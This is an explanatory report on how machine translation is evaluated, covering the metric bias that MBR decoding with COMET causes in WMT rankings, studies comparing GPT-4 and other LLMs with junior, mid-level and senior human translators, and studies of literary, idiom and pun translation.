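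The cause is fairly clear for Unbabel's system, which used COMET to choose its translations before the organisers used COMET for the automatic ranking. Unbabel used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, in which a model writes many candidate translations, a metric compares each candidate with the others, and the system keeps the one most similar to the rest according to that metric.

Suppose a model writes two candidate translations whose true quality is 80 and 78, and the metric's errors of −3 and +3 give them scores of 77 and 81. A system that chooses by metric score submits the worse one. If the organisers rank systems with the same metric, this system gets 81, while a rival that submitted the better translation gets 77. With dozens of candidates, it is more likely that at least one will score far too high, and the gap between the chosen translation's score and its real quality grows.

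The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* says that using quality estimation to choose among candidate translations can inflate automatic scores in the same way. A similar bias probably explains Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall, although the fall alone does not prove how Tencent tuned the system. The small model still had the best results in the constrained track, where it reached the top cluster in ten language pairs.

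Selecting translations by metric is especially risky when the candidates are all good, because the metrics can barely distinguish between them. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* tests this on the human scores from 2025. The Amsterdam team took eight random translations of each text and measured how well metrics and LLM judges reproduced the annotators' order, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The best of the trained metrics reached 5.2 for English–Chinese and 8.6 for English–Russian, while the best LLM judges reached 23.1 and 30.8. For English–Chinese, even the judge that picked the top translation most often did so only 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

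Kanojia and colleagues ran into this weakness in their own 2026 entry. To build substitute references for language pairs that had no human ones, they generated about 80,000 candidate translations with seven models and used a quality-estimation metric to choose among them. In an early version of the selection, a language-identification program flagged 154 of 3,277 documents as being in the wrong language, though the program made a few mistakes. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because fluent Russian had scored higher than correct Kazakh.

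The team added a penalty for translations in the wrong language, which solved that problem, and relied on the metric MetricX to judge quality. Annotators later scored the chosen translations as a competing system. Where the team had used MetricX to choose a translation by Gemini or GPT-5.5, their entry was within about two points of the six leading systems. Where they had chosen one by any of five open models, it was 14 to 17 points behind. The texts in the second group were no harder, since Gemini's own entry scored almost the same on both groups.

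MetricX had rated Google's TranslateGemma, an open translation model, above both Gemini and GPT-5.5. Annotators gave the TranslateGemma translations that the team submitted an average score of 54.1, compared with 80.9 for those from Gemini. This overstates how bad TranslateGemma is, because annotators saw only the translations that the metric had selected, which would tend to be ones it had overrated. The result is still strong evidence against using a metric to choose translations, and against any ranking based on the same kind of score. In 2026 WMT stopped publishing preliminary automatic rankings.

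### Beating the reference and beating a professional

A system that ranks above the human reference may not translate better than professionals in general, because the reference is one agency's work on one occasion and agencies vary. In 2024, different sponsors paid for different language pairs, and each used its own supplier. The organisers checked the references with GEMBA, which gave the lowest scores to Hindi and Russian. The Russian supplier improved its translation when shown the result. The Hindi supplier insisted that its work was flawless, but the organisers considered it substandard, and annotators later placed it in the third cluster.

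In 2026, human translations ranked very differently depending on whether they were written from scratch or post-edited from machine output. Human annotators ranked translation from scratch first and sometimes ranked post-editing below several machine systems. The automatic judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reversed this order, giving post-editing an average rank of 1.3 and translation from scratch 13.3, behind many machine systems. One possible reason is that post-edited text keeps much of the machine's wording, which an LLM judge may rate higher than people do.

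The scoring method can also change which system wins. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) rescored eight systems that WMT's annotators had already judged with ESA. WMT's scores put seven of the eight in the same cluster. The paper's own ESA ratings separated the eight into six clusters, and a more detailed protocol produced seven. The order of the systems changed with the protocol and with the quality being scored. Machine systems scored higher than the human reference on accuracy, which counts against the idea that LLMs win only by sounding fluent. But a client might still prefer a slightly less accurate human translation.

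Seven of 11 human references were in the top cluster in 2024 and six of 15 in 2025, but this fall is not a reliable measure of machine progress. Only eight language pairs appeared in both years. The 2025 texts were harder, and two pairs used MQM instead of ESA. The choice of texts should, if anything, have helped the human translators, because the organisers picked passages that they expected machines to translate badly. The machines' 2025 result is therefore impressive, but the change in languages and agencies could account for the whole difference between the counts.

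## Comparisons with human translators, in ordinary and literary text

Whether a model translates as well as a person depends on who it is compared with. Someone who grew up bilingual may never have learned to translate. Professional translators have learned to, and often specialise in contracts, medicine or software. Expert literary translators must also reproduce an author's voice, which a good translator of contracts may be unable to do. WMT's rankings don't distinguish between these kinds of translator, because an agency may assign a reference translation to a beginner or a veteran.

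### Untrained bilinguals

The lowest of these standards comes from a series of surveys in which AI Impacts asks AI researchers to forecast progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. One milestone is machine translation that roughly matches the work of someone who speaks both languages fluently but is not a skilled translator. The machine must reach that level "for most types of text, and for most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The milestone counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build such a system within a year if it wanted to.

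In the 2016 survey, the median forecast for the milestone was 2023 according to Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and 2024 according to Slator, a translation industry news site. In the 2022 survey, the median was 2027. The 2023 respondents expected the milestone slightly sooner than the 2022 respondents did, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues show the 2023 forecast only on a chart, where it comes before the forecast for an AI that can fine-tune an LLM by itself. Respondents thought such an AI was at least as likely as not by 2028.

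Such forecasts are poor evidence of when AI reached a milestone. Alexander points out that the 2022 respondents gave 2027 as the date for an AI that could win the World Series of Poker, although a program had beaten one of the tournament's champions in 2019. Alexander also listed the translation milestone as not yet reached, but admitted that such judgments are subjective.

Models have very probably since passed the level of untrained bilinguals. Researchers rarely test such people, but a system that matches paid translators should also match people with no training, and at WMT in 2025 the best systems outscored the agency's translation in most language pairs. Models' weakness in literary translation does not rule this out, since most untrained bilinguals would translate a novel badly too.

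### GPT-4 and three levels of professional

*Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared a November 2023 version of GPT-4 with translators from Lan-Bridge, a translation company where two of the authors work. A typical junior translator was a language graduate student with one or two years in the industry. Mid-level translators had three to five years' experience or were native speakers of the target language. Senior translators had at least ten years' experience, a professional certificate and a score of 99% on the company's quarterly tests. The researchers banned machine assistance because they had found that translators now rely on it heavily.

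The test had 1,600 sentences. Each direction between English and Chinese, English and Russian, and Chinese and Hindi had 200, and another 200 each from technology and biomedicine were translated from Chinese to English. No junior translators worked on Chinese–Hindi because too few were available. SeamlessM4T, an NMT system from Meta, was the machine baseline.

Expert annotators marked errors using a version of MQM with 13 categories. They saw all the translations of a sentence together but did not know who or what had produced each one. Two annotators worked independently, and two more then checked and corrected the results.

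| Translator | Minor errors | Major errors | Accuracy errors | Fluency errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | 29.5 | 17.4 | 28.3 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4 | 20.4 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| Junior | 18.2 | 3.3 | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| Mid-level | 20.2 | 3.3 | 12.6 | 10.7 |
| Senior | 12.0 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

Lower scores are better. To calculate them, the team weighted each error by the share of the translation it covered. In the last two columns, a major error also counts three times as much as a minor one.

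GPT-4 did about as well as the junior and mid-level translators, but its score for major errors was twice that of the senior translators. The senior translators were ahead mainly in fluency, where GPT-4's error score was more than double theirs. Its error score for accuracy was 40% higher than theirs.

The study cannot place GPT-4 more precisely than that, because the mid-level translators did no better overall than the juniors. The juniors' scores may also be too favorable, since they exclude Chinese–Hindi, where everyone made more errors. Each level probably had very few translators. In biomedicine, for example, the paper attributes a run of errors in formality and consistency to a single mid-level translator.

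Even experts found it hard to agree on which translations were better. In a preliminary test, six of them compared 40 Chinese-to-English translations by professionals with GPT-4's versions. On average they preferred GPT-4's version about 15 times out of 40, but only one of the six showed a statistically significant preference for the human translations. Most pairs of experts preferred the same translation only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

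### The errors each made

Mistranslation was the most common error for every group. GPT-4 stood out for errors in names, terms and grammar. It translated the name of a police unit, the Safer Transport Command, into Chinese as a "safer traffic command centre", and called the company Giant Interactive Group "Giant Network Group". Yan and colleagues suggest that human translators avoid such mistakes partly by looking names up, so giving a model web search should fix many of them.

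GPT-4 also followed the source wording too closely. It translated "It's just a white screen" almost word for word into stiff Chinese, while the human translator wrote that the page displayed blank. Raunak and colleagues had found GPT models less literal than Microsoft Translator, so GPT's translations seem to have been freer than those of NMT systems but still more literal than those of good human translators.

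Human translators were more likely than GPT-4 to add content. One translated a sports comment about a player called Daley "entering his 2nd year" as saying that Daley was two years old. Even senior translators made additions, but GPT-4 almost never invented content, and neither omissions nor additions were among its five most common errors.

Some of the human translations were poor. As an example of GPT-4's weak grammar, the paper quotes its translation of a car review, which contains a list whose items don't match grammatically. In the same passage, the human translator wrote that "the dashboard is designed to be circular", mistranslating a Chinese idiom that praises the design. GPT-4 correctly called the design "noteworthy".

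### Differences between languages

The senior translators' advantage came mostly from translation between Chinese and English, where their accuracy score was 12.4 and GPT-4's was 29.6 (lower is better). The gap in fluency was even wider. Between Russian and English, GPT-4 and the senior translators were level on both measures. But SeamlessM4T was about level with them too, so the Russian test may have been too easy to reveal differences between them. Its sentences came from the 2022 WMT test set, which was already public when OpenAI released this version of GPT-4, so the model may have seen them in training.

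From Chinese to English, GPT-4 was less accurate and less fluent than the junior translators in all three subject areas. But it was more accurate than they were across both directions combined, so it must have been more accurate than they were when translating into Chinese. This is unexpected, because LLMs usually translate better into English than out of it.

The results for Hindi are too inconsistent to rely on. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, July 2024), an earlier report on the study, ranked GPT-4 last for translation between Chinese and Hindi, behind SeamlessM4T. In the November version, GPT-4 is as accurate as the senior translators, and SeamlessM4T's error score is more than four times GPT-4's. Both versions report identical figures for agreement between annotators, which suggests that the team re-analysed the same annotations. The earlier charts for each language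 counted only major errors, which may explain part of the reversal, but the later version does not discuss the reversal.

The earlier version also put GPT-4 clearly behind mid-level translators. Both versions support the narrower finding that GPT-4 was close to junior translators and well behind senior ones. Even this finding may overstate GPT-4's ability, because the test used separate sentences. Läubli and colleagues had found that professionals saw a bigger human advantage when they judged whole articles than when they judged single sentences.

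GPT-4 is now three years old, and newer models do better on benchmarks and in the WMT competitions. The best models may now match senior translators on some texts, but confirming this from the WMT results would require knowing how experienced the agencies' translators were.

### Novels and short stories

The value of context is clearer in literary translation. In *Large Language Models Effectively Leverage Document-Level Context for Literary Translation, but Critical Errors Persist*, Karpinska and Iyyer (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on paragraphs from novels in 18 language pairs. The model produced some translations a whole paragraph at a time and others sentence by sentence. Translators fluent in both languages then marked errors and chose the version they preferred.

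They preferred the whole-paragraph versions, which had fewer mistranslations, grammar errors and inconsistencies of style. One likely reason is that a sentence in a novel often depends on the one before it. Japanese, for example, often leaves out the subject of a sentence. The previous sentence usually makes the subject clear, but a model given only "went home" has to guess whether to write "he", "she" or "they" in English.

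Even when GPT-3.5 translated a whole paragraph at once, it still made serious errors, such as leaving out content, and Karpinska and Iyyer concluded that preserving the author's voice still required a human translator. The preference test compared machine translations only with one another, so it could not show how close GPT-3.5's translations came to published ones.

Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024) made that comparison in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* They collected published human translations of literary paragraphs in four language pairs, along with the output of nine machine systems. The results depended heavily on the scoring method:

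| Judges | Method | How often they favoured the human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | Overall rating | about 94% |
| Students | Choosing the best and worst versions | about 82% |
| Students | Marking errors (MQM) | about 42% |

The two student results are the most informative. Students usually preferred the published translation when they chose between whole translations, but when they marked errors, it scored higher than the best LLMs less than half the time. A published translator may depart from the literal wording to keep a joke or a rhythm, and an annotator looking for errors can mark that as a mistake without crediting what it achieves. The difference between professionals and students is harder to interpret, because the 94% and 82% results came from different methods.

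In the study, GPT-4o did much better than older models, but the LLM translations were still more literal and less varied than the human ones. Automatic metrics identified the human translation at most about 20% of the time, less often than the students did.

Ordinary readers may be less critical of machine translation. In *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation* (2024), Wu and colleagues built a system of LLM agents that took the roles of a translation company's staff, including translators, editors and a proofreader, and used it to translate chapters of Chinese web novels into English. Readers who saw only the English preferred the system's version to the human reference, even though its BLEU scores were lower.

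This is compatible with the professionals' strong preference for published translations. Readers who see only the English can judge whether a chapter reads well, but not whether it has lost a plot detail or changed a character's tone. Fast, clear prose also tends to suit web novels, and their human translations may be weaker than those a literary publisher commissions and edits. The LLM version may be good enough for readers who mainly want to follow the story, but most publishers of literary fiction would want someone to check it against the original.

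### Idioms, puns and cultural references

Much of the difficulty in literary translation comes from language that has no direct equivalent, and marketing relies on such language too. *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs on translating five English marketing emails into 15 languages. Five native speakers of each language rated the translations from 0 to 3, first each email as a whole and then 25 phrases selected from the emails. The study comes from Appen, which supplies training data and human ratings to AI developers.

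GPT-5 had the highest average for whole emails, at 2.10, followed by Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 1.97 and Mistral Medium 3.1 at 1.84. The differences among these three were not statistically significant. The average over all seven models was 1.68, and Aya Expanse 8B, a small open model, scored 1.09.

The type of phrase mattered more than the choice of model. Across all the models, references to holidays averaged 2.20 and other cultural references 2.19, compared with 1.65 for idioms and 1.45 for puns. The models also left idioms in English more often than any other type of phrase. The averages exclude these cases, so the 1.65 probably overstates how well the models translated idioms.

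The gap between figurative language and the other phrases was statistically significant, but the exact scores are based on only four puns and four idioms in the emails. Ratings varied more from phrase to phrase than from rater to rater, so a different set of puns could have produced a noticeably different average. Raters also agreed less about puns and idioms than about the other phrases.

Van Doren and colleagues rated no human translations, so the score of 1.45 for puns does not show how far the models fall short of human translators. Many puns have no good translation, and a professional would often write a new joke instead. The researchers prompted the models only for a translation for use in a particular country, and the models might have translated more freely if told they could adapt the humour. The results do show that a model can translate most of a text well and still fail at the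 phrases that make it distinctive.

### Why literary texts scored highest at WMT in 2025

In the 2025 WMT results, literary texts received higher scores than news, speech or social media posts, largely because of how the texts were chosen. Kocmi and colleagues deliberately picked hard passages of news, speech and social media, but they did not have enough literary material to do the same for fiction. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that fiction is the easiest kind of text for machines to translate.

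The English literary text was also a single work, the first two chapters of an amateur story posted on the website Archive of Our Own in April 2025. Its sentences averaged about 11 words, compared with more than 24 in the news articles. The Japanese texts were two short stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō from 1938 and 1942, which the organisers chose partly because modern readers would find the prose accessible. Good scores on these texts are weak evidence of how well a model would translate a novelist with a dense or unusual style.

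The scoring method probably raised the scores further. In both ESA and MQM, annotators start by marking errors, and a flat but correct sentence may contain nothing to mark. ESA's overall score gives them only some room to penalise dull writing. A translation of a story can therefore score well even if it loses the narrator's voice. The students in Zhang, Zhao and Eger's study favoured the human version half as often when they marked errors as when they chose between whole translations.
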